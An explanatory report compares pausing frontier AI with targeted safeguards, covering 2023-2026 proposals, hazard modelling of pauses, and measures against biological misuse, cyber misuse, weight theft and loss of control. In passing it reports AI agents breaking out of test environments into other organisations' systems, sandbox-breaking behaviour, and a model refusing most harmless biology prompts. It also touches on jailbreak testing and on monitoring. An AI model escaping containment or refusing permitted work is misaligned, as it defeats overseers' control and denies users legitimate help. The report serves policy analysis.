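# Pausing frontier AI development or targeting specific risks: how the two compare under deep uncertainty

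## What are the options, and why is the uncertainty called deep?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building stronger ones. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, do most of this work. They train each model with software that runs through very large amounts of data and adjusts the model until it performs well. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run AI models. It matters for policy because officials can count chips and find data centres, whereas a researcher can keep a better training method secret.

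Many of the people who build frontier AI models think future ones could do enormous damage. Governments and companies can respond by stopping or slowing development as a whole, by acting against particular dangers while development continues, or by combining the two.

Any rule for frontier AI must define which models count as frontier, commonly by training compute or by danger. *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives the example of a ban on models that take more training compute than GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model that year. Compute is easy to check, but companies can stay under the limit by training more efficiently. A civil-society appeal of September 2026 instead opposed models with "the potential to cause severe or widespread harm". This definition tracks what people care about, but somebody has to judge a model's danger before the model exists.

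### Kinds of moratorium

A moratorium, or pause, is a halt to training or developing AI beyond a stated level. It can last for a fixed time, until a condition is met, or indefinitely.

The best-known request for a pause dates from March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The institute asked all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of scientists and business people signed the letter. No leading laboratory stopped, and the companies have since trained several generations of stronger models.

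The letter set off a long argument about what a pause should be. Later that year Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a debate among forecasters and activists, all of whom thought AI dangerous. According to *Pause For Thought*, the participants could not agree on what "pause" meant, and none would defend a plain six-month halt, although many had signed the letter. Most people expected the companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run anyway, and after the halt the world would be roughly where it had been. The proposals the participants did defend differed in what would stop, who would stop, and when the pause would end.

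One way pauses differ is in what they stop. A halt to training keeps stronger models from appearing but leaves existing ones in use, with whatever dangers they carry. A halt to deployment keeps new models away from customers, but a company could still build them and use them internally. This gap is serious because AI models already write software and analyse experiments for the teams that develop their successors, as Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress* explains. If this goes far enough, it becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models with less and less human work in each round.

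A halt to chip production would affect everyone who needs compute, including developers who ignore the law. It would also be slow to take effect, because the chips already in data centres would keep running, and it would affect many users who have nothing to do with frontier AI. The 2023 debaters mostly wanted a milder policy, in which governments would monitor powerful chips at home and refuse to export them to countries outside the agreement. The essay warns that this would work only for a while. As training methods improve and hardware gets cheaper, a laptop might one day be enough, and a government that still wanted a total stop would then have to restrict ordinary computers.

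A company can pause alone if it has a lead, meaning the time a rival would need to reach its present level. *Pause For Thought* calls it a "surgical pause" when the leading laboratory waits until just before AI becomes dangerous, then uses its lead for safety work. But nobody may know when that moment has come or how long the lead is. Companies do pause on a small scale. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November 2026 that his company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, Common Dreams reports. If one country pauses, all its companies stop together and none gains on another, but foreign developers can catch up. A pause by all countries would remove that problem but would need a treaty and a way to detect cheating.

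A moratorium can end on a set date, end when a condition is met, or be permanent. A date is clear, but it arrives whether or not anything has become safer. A condition can tie the end of the moratorium to improvements in safety. David Manheim, one of the 2023 debaters, wanted a pause only until governments had set up an agency to inspect new frontier models, much as the US Food and Drug Administration inspects medicines. But someone has to decide that the condition has been met, and if nobody ever does, the moratorium becomes permanent. Matthew Barnett raised this danger in the same debate, citing the ban on above-ground nuclear tests as a supposedly temporary measure that stayed in place.

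### Targeted measures and pacing

A targeted measure is a rule or safeguard that addresses one identified risk, such as biological misuse or model theft, while letting development continue. One example is containing models that can hack. On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists, including AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards for such models and keep a register of serious incidents, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. They want developers to start by keeping frontier models "air-gapped", or physically cut off from outside networks. Companies that followed these rules could still train stronger models.

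Pacing means slowing frontier AI development without stopping it. For instance, Amodei has suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before they use a powerful new model to develop its successor. There is no sharp line between pacing and a moratorium, because a long enough wait is effectively a pause.

### Who asks for what at the end of 2026

The broadest demand comes from civil society. On 29 September 2026 a coalition of groups working on digital rights, labour, the environment and other causes called for an immediate global moratorium on frontier AI. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* gives the size of the coalition, and Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reproduces the text. The signatories address investors as well as governments and companies,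 and ask them to pause their financing. They would lift the moratorium on five conditions:

- independent assessment of models before release, against internationally agreed standards;
- disclosure of safety spending, incidents and failed tests;
- human rights and environmental duties, with civil and criminal liability for executives;
- a prohibition of capabilities that nobody can reliably control, including runaway recursive self-improvement;
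- strict controls on AI in critical sectors such as health and finance.

These conditions require international standards and criminal liability, which take years to negotiate even when governments are willing, so in practice the coalition is asking for a long pause.

In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most mental work, and temporarily pause advanced AI development in general. The pause would end once a new federal agency had rules and review processes in place. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison.

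The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have described superintelligence in two ways. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covers systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The release from the bill's introduction, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, refers instead to systems that exceed human performance across most domains. Both descriptions also cover AI able to disempower humanity. The difference matters because some models arguably already match people across a broad range of tasks, and banning those would outlaw existing products. The bill also contains targeted measures. Casar said it would immediately halt certain dangerous capabilities, such as developing biochemical weapons.

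Several current employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. But the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

In November, four advocacy groups asked a California court to stop five companies from developing and releasing new models, according to Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*. The groups argue that knowingly building such dangerous systems is a public nuisance.

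| Proposal | What stops | Who stops | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter of 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories | After at least six months |
| Civil-society call | Development, deployment, sale and financing of frontier AI | Everyone | When five conditions hold |
| Pause in the bill by Sanders and Casar | Advanced AI development | The United States | When a new agency has rules and reviews |
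| Ban in the same bill | Development and deployment of superintelligence | The United States, then others by agreement | Never |
| Lawsuit in California | Development and release of new models | Five companies | When guardrails exist |

People inside the industry have asked for less. *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, in The Business Times, reported that more than 1,100 employees of leading companies launched a statement on 28 July 2026. The page of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) later put the count at 1,386. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed it. The signatories want the US government to back international work on the technical and political methods needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI research becomes automated, but they don't specify when those methods should be used. Their reason is that each company and each country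 is under pressure not to slow down alone. Ilya Sutskever, who heads the company Safe Superintelligence, cautioned when he signed that the effort works only if it is international and that a bad implementation could make things worse.

President Trump has refused to slow AI development. When Amodei and other executives called for a slower pace in September 2026, he said the warnings were exaggerated and blamed them on "negative forces", according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). He pushed back against safety rules three times in three days (Scribner, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, 2026). His main reason is China. He treats leadership in AI as a contest between the two powers and wants as little regulation as possible in order to win it, according to Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026). On 19 November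 he told a summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of robust regulation" (Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*).

However, in a television interview that month, Trump said he did not mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States a distant second to China. Al Bayan's *لا مانع من فرض ضوابط.. ترامب يغيّر نبرته بشأن الذكاء الاصطناعي* reports the remark and notes that it is still unclear how open he is to them.

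### Risk and deep uncertainty

Uncertainty is called deep when the people making a decision do not know, or do not agree on, how actions lead to outcomes or how likely the outcomes are. A fire insurer, by contrast, deals with ordinary risk. It does not know whether a particular house will burn, but it has records of a great many houses, and a competitor with the same records will set nearly the same premium. There is no such record of AI catastrophes. Many people still estimate the probability of one, but the estimates of those who would have to act together differ widely, and these people share no evidence that would force their estimates closer.

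The value of a pause depends on both the chance of catastrophe and how a pause would change it, as an invented example shows. Suppose a catastrophe would do 100 units of harm and a pause would do 3. Anna puts the chance of catastrophe without a pause at 20 per cent and thinks a pause would halve it, so she expects a pause to prevent 10 units of harm, for a net gain of 7. Ben also thinks a pause would halve the chance, but he starts from 1 per cent, so he expects it to prevent half a unit, for a net loss of 2.5. Carla agrees with Anna about the 20 per cent but thinks a pause would hand the lead to a careless rival and raise the chance to 25 per cent, so she expects a net loss of 8. Averaging Anna's and Carla's estimates of the danger without a pause would not settle their disagreement, because they differ only about what a pause would do.

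People disagree more widely than that about how dangerous the default is. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill, called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path. An Anthropic employee put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *UN calls for ‘urgent action’ to rein in AI*. But the AI researcher Yann LeCun sees recent security incidents mainly as engineering failures. New evidence does not easily bring the camps together, because they interpret it differently. In 2026 AI agents broke out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Two heads of AI safety organisations, cited in El Cronista's *UN: AI experts demand independent inspections*, attribute the absence of a major catastrophe so far to luck or to the narrow goals that the models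 happened to be pursuing. LeCun could conclude from the same break-ins that test environments need better engineering.

People also disagree about the main danger. Sanders and Casar mainly fear AI that escapes human control or is controlled by the wrong people. The civil-society coalition mentions extinction but writes more about fraud, surveillance, lost jobs and concentrated wealth, which it regards as present harms. Quintin Pope argued in the 2023 debate that the biggest threat was the concentration of power in the hands of dictators or corporations, and he opposed rules that would gather AI in a few supposedly safer companies. Trump's main concern is avoiding second place. Opinions of a targeted measure can therefore range from excellent to nearly useless, depending on whether it addresses the risk a person fears.

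People also disagree about whether more time would help. *Pacing the Frontier* calls for the option to "buy time" for security and oversight. Nora Belrose, the most prominent opponent of a pause in 2023, had already argued that researchers learn how to make AI safe by experimenting on advanced models, and that what they wrote before such models existed led the field into dead ends. In her view, a month without stronger models is worth much less than a month with them. Manheim concluded from that debate that most of the differences were about predictions and few were about values, which is mildly encouraging because events can publicly show a prediction to be wrong.

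People's positions on a pause most often depend on how they think rivals would respond. Belrose expected countries outside a pause to invest heavily and leap ahead, with less care for safety. Manheim answered that arms-limitation treaties and the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals had done real good, even where they fell short of their aims. People also disagree about what China is doing now. Trump says that it imposes no restrictions of the kind he is asked to accept, while Garekar notes that it pursues its own AI governance.

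### The default outcome

In this report, a policy lowers risk if it leaves less risk than the default outcome, which is what would happen if no policy were added to those already in force or clearly coming. The default already includes some rules and voluntary commitments. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that created a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Six large companies have since signed a voluntary White House accord on safety measures. The European Union has its AI Act, which its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, considers sufficient against rogue AI. The United States has moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in several other countries. The default excludes the Sanders and Casar bill because it isn't clear that the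 bill will pass.

The definition also excludes laws that governments might pass in a panic. Garekar judges that significant safety legislation or global cooperation is unlikely before major incidents occur. Someone who is calm about AI because they expect a first disaster to bring strict rules is predicting a change of policy, and may still think the default outcome would be quite bad.

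## When does extra time lower the total risk?

In the invented example, Anna and Carla disagreed about how a pause would change the chance of catastrophe, and each assumed a figure. Economists who try to derive such a figure start from the hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet.

The cumulative hazard, H, is the sum of the monthly hazards. If the hazard is 0.01 a month for a year, H is 0.12. The chance of getting through any one month is 99 per cent, so the chance of getting through all twelve is 0.99^12, or about 89 per cent. For a hazard that acts continuously, the chance of survival is e^(−H), where e is about 2.718, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), which is 11 per cent in this example. This probability is close to H when H is small but grows more slowly than H, because a catastrophe of this kind can happen only once. A cumulative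 hazard of 1.386 gives a probability of 75 per cent, and doubling that hazard raises the probability only to 94 per cent.

### State hazard and step hazard

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state hazard from step hazard in 2014. State hazard builds up for as long as a model of a given capability exists and is used, because each month of use brings more chances for the model to act against its developers' intentions or for a criminal to misuse it. Developers incur step hazard when they move to a more capable model, whose properties nobody yet knows. This hazard depends on the size of the move, regardless of how long the move takes.

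Suppose a company takes ten months to reach a new level of capability. The models it uses along the way carry a state hazard of 0.01 a month, and the gain in capability carries a total step hazard of 0.10. The cumulative hazard is 0.20, which means an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe. If the company takes twenty months to reach the same model, the accumulated state hazard doubles from 0.10 to 0.20 while the step hazard stays at 0.10, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 26 per cent.

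A full halt stops step hazard only while it lasts. When development resumes, the company takes the same steps it would have taken anyway. So a temporary pause lowers the total risk only if something happens in the meantime to make those steps safer. Researchers might learn how to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, or how to test them properly. A government might set up the kind of inspection agency that Manheim wanted.

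### What a month of pause is worth

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) turns this into a calculable condition. Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and the paper is a preprint that has not been through journal review. He built the model to study caps on monthly hazard, but its analysis of pauses doesn't depend on them. In the model, one AI company divides its compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research produces knowledge that lowers the hazard of every later AI model by the same proportion.

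Let m be the fraction by which a month of safety research lowers later hazard, A the hazard still ahead, and w the hazard of spending a month at the present level of capability. A short pause lowers cumulative hazard by about m × A − w per month, so it helps when the research removes more hazard than the waiting adds. Gan assumes here that after the pause the company follows the same path it would have followed without one, only later.

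By this condition, a pause is most valuable to people who think today's models are fairly safe and future ones very dangerous. A halt to training leaves today's models in use, so people who think those models are already the main danger have less reason to want a halt and more reason to want the models withdrawn.

### From 75 to 40 per cent

Gan's main example comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental work. The group estimates that this period would last 18 months at full speed and carry a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, by which Gan means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Gan adds a 12-month pause at the start of the period, during which safety research continues at its usual rate and compute doesn't grow.

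| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative hazard without a pause | −ln(1 − 0.75) | 1.386 |
| Share of later hazard that remains after 12 months of learning | e^(−12 × 0.0861) | 0.356 |
| Later hazard after the pause | 1.386 × 0.356 | 0.493 |
| Hazard of waiting | 0.00235 × 7.48 | 0.018 |
| New cumulative hazard | 0.493 + 0.018 | 0.511 |
| New probability of catastrophe | 1 − e^(−0.511) | 40 per cent |

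The value of m is 0.0861, so each month of research lowers all later hazard by 8.3 per cent. Waiting adds little risk because the model in use at the start has a hazard of only 0.00235 a month. The twelve-month pause carries only as much risk as 7.48 months at that starting hazard, because the research also makes the existing model safer as the pause goes on.

Gan assumed the pause's effect on risk, so the table is not evidence that a pause would work. The AI Futures Project had judged that a system of outside assessors and risk limits would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 per cent. Gan treated that system as equivalent to a 12-month pause and solved for the value of m that would produce 40 per cent, to find out how productive safety research would have to be. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers hazard, and Gan says that his numbers are implications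 of the group's judgments, not estimates.

Many people would start from a much lower figure than 75 per cent. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 per cent by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 per cent. If one scales all the hazards down by the same proportion and keeps m the same, the pause still removes 63 per cent of the cumulative hazard. It would lower a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe to about 10 per cent, and a 10 per cent chance to about 4 per cent. The pause therefore lowers risk under both estimates, but the lower the starting risk, the fewer percentage points there are to weigh against the pause's drawbacks.

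### If safety research achieves nothing

If m is zero, waiting has no benefit but still adds hazard. In the example, an idle year at the start adds 0.028 to the cumulative hazard and raises the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 75.7 per cent. That increase is small, but it grows quickly if the idle year comes later, when the models are more capable. By the end of the 18 months, the state hazard at full speed is about 0.60 a month, some 250 times its starting value.

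A long slowdown does worse than an idle year at the start, because the company spends extra time at every level of capability, including the most dangerous ones. In Gan's example, a company cuts capability research from 50 to 7.7 per cent of its compute, which lengthens the 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, the chance of catastrophe rises by 5.4 percentage points.

These calculations for the idle pause hold compute fixed, but in practice compute keeps growing. When Gan lets compute double every six months throughout, an idle 12-month pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points. The company resumes with four times as much compute as before, so it spends less time at the later, more dangerous levels. An idle pause that starts after month 12.8 still raises the risk.

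Letting companies go faster later would be an odd reason to recommend a pause. The result also depends on the assumption, which many people would reject, that rushing through a series of steps is no more dangerous than taking them one at a time. The AI Futures Project itself worries that companies could race ahead with their idle chips as soon as an international agreement to hold back lapsed, a stored-up capacity known as a compute overhang.

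### What the company does during the pause

In Gan's scenario, a company that stops capability research frees half of its compute, and how it uses that half makes a large difference. If it moves the compute into safety research, that research gets eleven times its usual share, but learning speeds up only 2.16 times because Gan assumes strongly diminishing returns. The company could also stop safety research and use all its compute to serve customers, a kind of pause that the AI Futures Project includes among its options. Gan assumes that the company would then still learn at half the usual speed, for instance by studying the models that customers use.

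| Use of compute during the pause | Speed of learning | Hazard saved by the first month | Latest start at which a short pause still helps | Chance of catastrophe after a 12-month pause at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it serves customers | 0.5 | 0.057 | Month 14.8 | 57 per cent |
| Safety research keeps its usual share | 1 | 0.117 | Month 15.9 | 40 per cent |
| Freed compute goes to safety research | 2.16 | 0.255 | Month 16.7 | 15 per cent |

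The 0.057 and the 57 per cent come from putting the slower learning into Gan's formulas. The half speed is an illustrative guess, and these figures probably make the customers-only pause look better than it would be. If a company that spent the year selling its existing models learned nothing from them, the pause would only add the hazard of waiting.

So a law that bans training but has no provisions for safety research could achieve much less than its supporters expect. The value of the halt requested in the 2023 open letter would have depended on what the laboratories did with the time. Gan counts only compute, but a real company would also have to move staff to safety research. An engineer skilled at making models more capable may need months to become useful there, which is another reason to expect less than the 15 per cent shown in the table.

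A company can also gain safety knowledge without any delay. In the companion preprint *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) considers taking the extra compute for safety from customers while capability research continues on schedule. Customers lose 11.5 per cent of the value of their services over the 18 months, and the company puts the most compute into safety early on. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent on the lower starting judgment. Supporters of a pause should therefore compare it with a serious safety programme alongside full-speed capability research, because comparing it with the present level of safety effort makes a pause look better than it is.

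### Early or late

Under Gan's main assumptions, pausing early in the 18 months leaves total risk lower than pausing late. As development proceeds, the models in use become more dangerous, so waiting adds more risk, and less future hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. The next table applies Gan's equations to a one-month pause at different dates, with safety research at its usual share.

| Start of the pause | Hazard still ahead | Saved by a month of research | Cost of waiting a month | Net saving |
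|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 1.39 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| Month 12 | 1.23 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| Month 15.9 | 0.93 | 0.080 | 0.082 | About 0 |
| Month 17 | 0.66 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

The value of a one-month pause falls slowly over the first year and then sharply. This matters for the "surgical pause" from the 2023 debate, which relies on stopping at the last safe moment. A laboratory that paused at month 12 would still get three quarters of the value of pausing at the start. But if it misjudged the date and paused five months later, the pause would do more harm than one at the start does good. The date would be easy to misjudge because recursive self-improvement makes progress fastest at the end. In this scenario, AI models cover the upper half of the capability range in the last three months. A laboratory unsure of its position should therefore err on the early side,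 at least as far as catastrophe risk is concerned.

The exact months depend on Gan's assumptions. He put three quarters of the danger in the upper half of the capability range and split it evenly between state and step hazard. He also assumed that the danger ends after 18 months, perhaps because an AI that is still under control can help make its successors safe. If the danger continues beyond that, knowledge gained late also reduces the risk in the later period, which makes a late pause more attractive.

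### Knowledge that does not carry over

All of this assumes that what researchers learn from today's models will protect people from future ones. Belrose denied this in the 2023 debate. Amodei argues that today's models have made safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. He is optimistic about using extra time, but his point also suggests that an hour of research may achieve more next year than it would now.

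Gan models a 12-month pause that moves the freed compute into safety research, and tests whether the best start date changes if research becomes more productive or knowledge loses its value. If knowledge keeps its full value and research stays equally productive, it is best to pause at the very start, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by 60 percentage points. That is still the best date if research becomes three times as productive by the end of the period. If instead half of all knowledge becomes useless as models progress over the period, the best date moves to month 2.1, though starting then is hardly better than starting immediately. The pause then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 44 points.

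A long wait is worthwhile only when both things happen. The best start date is then month 9.2, and the pause cuts the probability by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for an immediate start. If the whole period takes 36 months instead of 18, losing half the knowledge alone moves the best start date from month 2.1 to month 21.3.

Belrose's view is more extreme than these cases. If early research were nearly worthless, m would start close to zero, and an early pause would resemble the idle year above. One could partly test this by checking which safety methods from, say, 2023 still work on current models, but that would cover only past jumps in capability, and the next one might be of a different kind.

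### The argument for going faster

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that people who worry about humanity's survival should usually want technology to advance faster. They consider technology in general, from nuclear weapons to vaccines, and model it as advancing through successive levels, each with its own hazard. To find the cumulative hazard, they multiply the hazard at each level by the time spent there and add the results. Faster progress shortens the time at every level, so the cumulative hazard falls, even if the hazard rises for some years.

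On this account, humanity can survive only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero. If technology stopped permanently at a level with any hazard, the cumulative hazard would grow without limit and catastrophe would eventually become certain. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the example of a shock that returned the world to 1924. The hazard might be lower for a time, but humanity would have to live through the last century's nuclear standoffs again.

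They also argue that as people grow richer, an extra bit of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a sensible government spends more on safety. Hazard first rises with technology and then falls. In their illustration, the present hazard is about 0.1 per cent a year, the long-run chance of survival is 65 per cent, and jumping ten years ahead raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. A newer version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk is typically above zero and may well be high.

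Some readers have taken this as a refutation of pauses, but a one-year pause differs from a permanent freeze and has to be judged by what happens during that year. *Strategy* (2026), from the business newsletter 2PM, calls the instinct to slow down in the face of danger "structurally misguided" and says that freezing progress guarantees eventual catastrophe. That is true of a permanent freeze in the model, but the catastrophe could be a long way off. At the starting hazard in Gan's scenario, with no learning, a freeze would take about 49 years to accumulate as much hazard as the 18 months at full speed.

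Gan accounts for state hazard in the same way as Trammell and Aschenbrenner, but differs from them over whether time makes a given level of technology safer. In their basic model, hazard depends only on how advanced technology is, so a year spent at one level adds risk without making that level safer. In Gan's model, researchers can build up protection while capability stands still. When he sets the productivity of safety research to zero and holds compute fixed, he also finds that a pause adds risk.

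Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give an example in which acceleration is disastrous. The hazard is proportional to technology, but safety measures divide it by (1 + t)² after t years, however fast technology grows. If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is 2 and humanity survives with a probability of about 14 per cent. If technology grows as the 1.5th power of 1 + t, the cumulative hazard is infinite and survival is impossible.

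They also consider the danger that comes from developing technology, which they call transition risk and which corresponds to step hazard. If each experiment carries a fixed risk however many others are running, speed does not change the total. But experiments might be more dangerous when many run at once, for example because inspectors cannot keep up. If the hazard per year rose with the square of the speed, halving the speed would halve the total step hazard, so a slowdown could lower risk even if nobody learned anything from it.

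Gan's assumption seems closer to the truth for a pause in frontier AI of about a year. People can use the time to test existing models, repair weak security and train inspectors while capability stands still. The wealth argument depends on changes over decades, which are too slow to help much within an 18-month takeoff. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of an earlier draft by Aschenbrenner, raised a related doubt, asking why the graphs covered hundreds of years when most discussions of AI risk cover the next 20 to 100. Although there is much support for the claim that time helps, there is little for the claim that each month removes 8.3 per cent of later hazard.

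Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result also requires all technologies to speed up together. They acknowledge that governments can often speed up some technologies and hold back others. They write that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well lower pandemic risk more than changing the pace of all research.

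## Which risks can targeted measures handle, and which do they miss?

A government can support vaccines and discourage pathogen engineering when the two are separate technologies. With frontier AI they often aren't, because the same model can help both a vaccine designer and a weapon maker. Targeted measures therefore have to distinguish dangerous uses from harmless ones, prevent theft of the model, or stop the model itself from doing damage. Much of the public evidence on how well these measures work comes from system cards, in which companies report safety tests of their own new models. Outside groups run some of the tests.

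### Biological misuse

An AI model could help someone without expert training make a biological weapon. Companies train their models to refuse such requests and add classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. They also give vetted researchers more freedom. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while Mythos has looser safeguards and organisations must apply to use it.

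To set up these safeguards, a company must know in advance which knowledge is dangerous and how much a model can do with it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 explains the two thresholds the company uses. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic placed Fable 5.1 at CB-1, with some uncertainty, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports the same result for that model.

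Anthropic had teams of experts work with Mythos 5.2 on hard biological problems. The blogger thezvi quotes the results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. No team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. He agrees that the model falls short of the CB-2 threshold and complains that nobody knows what score would have met it.

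Testers judge a safeguard by how often the model answers dangerous questions and how often it refuses harmless ones. The biosecurity group SecureBio uses 542 prompts written by specialists. Some cover topics that it thinks companies should restrict, some cover topics for verified researchers only, and the rest cover biology that everyone should be able to ask about. In SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), one Anthropic model was refusing most of the harmless prompts until early November, when the share it answered rose from about 37 per cent to 57 per cent. A test at launch is therefore a poor guide to how a safeguard will behave months later.

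The safeguards seem to stop dangerous requests when switched on. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers OpenAI's latest flagship model, released on 17 November. Versions with full safeguards refused every request for help with evading biosecurity screening. An early version without the classifiers rarely refused, so the model's own training had become a weak backup. SecureBio reported its preliminary findings on 30 October, and a week later OpenAI sent updated versions, which refused every request even without the classifiers.

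A classifier can block misuse only in the conversations it screens. Anthropic's biological classifiers did not cover its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are probably less dangerous than anonymous users, but no refusal test would have found this gap. Refusal tests also cannot show how many attacks the safeguards prevent, because biological attacks are too rare for anyone to detect a change in their number.

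### Cyber misuse

OpenAI rates a model's cyber capability as Critical if the model, given the right tools, needs no step-by-step human help to discover new flaws in a wide range of well-defended systems and turn them into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model at this level, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Its cyber safeguards resemble those for biology. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk.

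These safeguards work best if the company knows who is asking and why. An engineer who wants to repair a flaw and a criminal who wants to exploit it may send almost the same request. Anthropic therefore blocks penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system to find its weaknesses, on its public model and has people with a legitimate need apply through a verification programme.

Testers evaluate safeguards by trying to get around them, which they call jailbreaking, and by counting the harmless requests that the classifiers block. Tests of raw capability show how much damage a jailbreak could do. In OpenAI's test on recently disclosed browser flaws, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). No model broke into a fully protected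 target or solved any of the 15 hardest challenges.

The evidence on safeguards is mixed. Anthropic found no critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. OpenAI's two GPT-6.2 models resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra in early tests, so the company tightened their refusals. Infobae reports that this made the new models less useful than GPT-6 Astra for security work that OpenAI permits. Anthropic's classifiers, by contrast, block about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity requests in Fable 5.2 than in Fable 5.1, and the company considers them just as robust, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

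### Theft of model weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's classifiers, or retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. A single theft can therefore undo the safeguards against both biological and cyber misuse, and the developer cannot take the copy back.

Good security for model weights protects even against uses that nobody has thought of, because defenders don't need to predict what a thief would do with the model. They do need to know the ways into their own systems, including through employees and suppliers. Companies protect weights by isolating the computers that hold them, encrypting saved copies and limiting access. OpenAI isolated Astra and similar models more strictly and encrypted their saved copies. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers weight security alongside reviews of code changes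 and sandboxes, which are closed environments for running a model.

It is hard to measure how well security measures prevent theft. A company can hire people to attempt a break-in, but it can't publish much of what they find without helping real attackers. The absence of a known theft proves little, because a skilled thief might leave no trace. A list of security controls is weaker evidence than tests of whether a model refuses dangerous biology requests, because outsiders can repeat those tests.

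Rivals can also copy a model's abilities without stealing the file, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation, and the copy can have the original's capabilities without its safeguards. Anthropic told Help Net Security that distillation happens on an industrial scale. Anthropic had earlier reported that the techniques now used in Fable 5.2 cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 per cent. Distillers could still try to make up for the cut by using more accounts or taking more time.

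### Loss of control

Loss of control means AI models act against their developers' intentions and people cannot correct them. Companies train models to stay within their instructions, run them in sandboxes and monitor what they do. OpenAI's Control Room, built for GPT-6.2, monitors the models' tasks and can stop them. As a targeted measure against recursive self-improvement, Anthropic also limited how much its latest model improved at certain kinds of AI research, such as designing better language models.

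These measures require developers to know how a model will behave in situations that no test has reproduced and what it can do when it tries to avoid detection.

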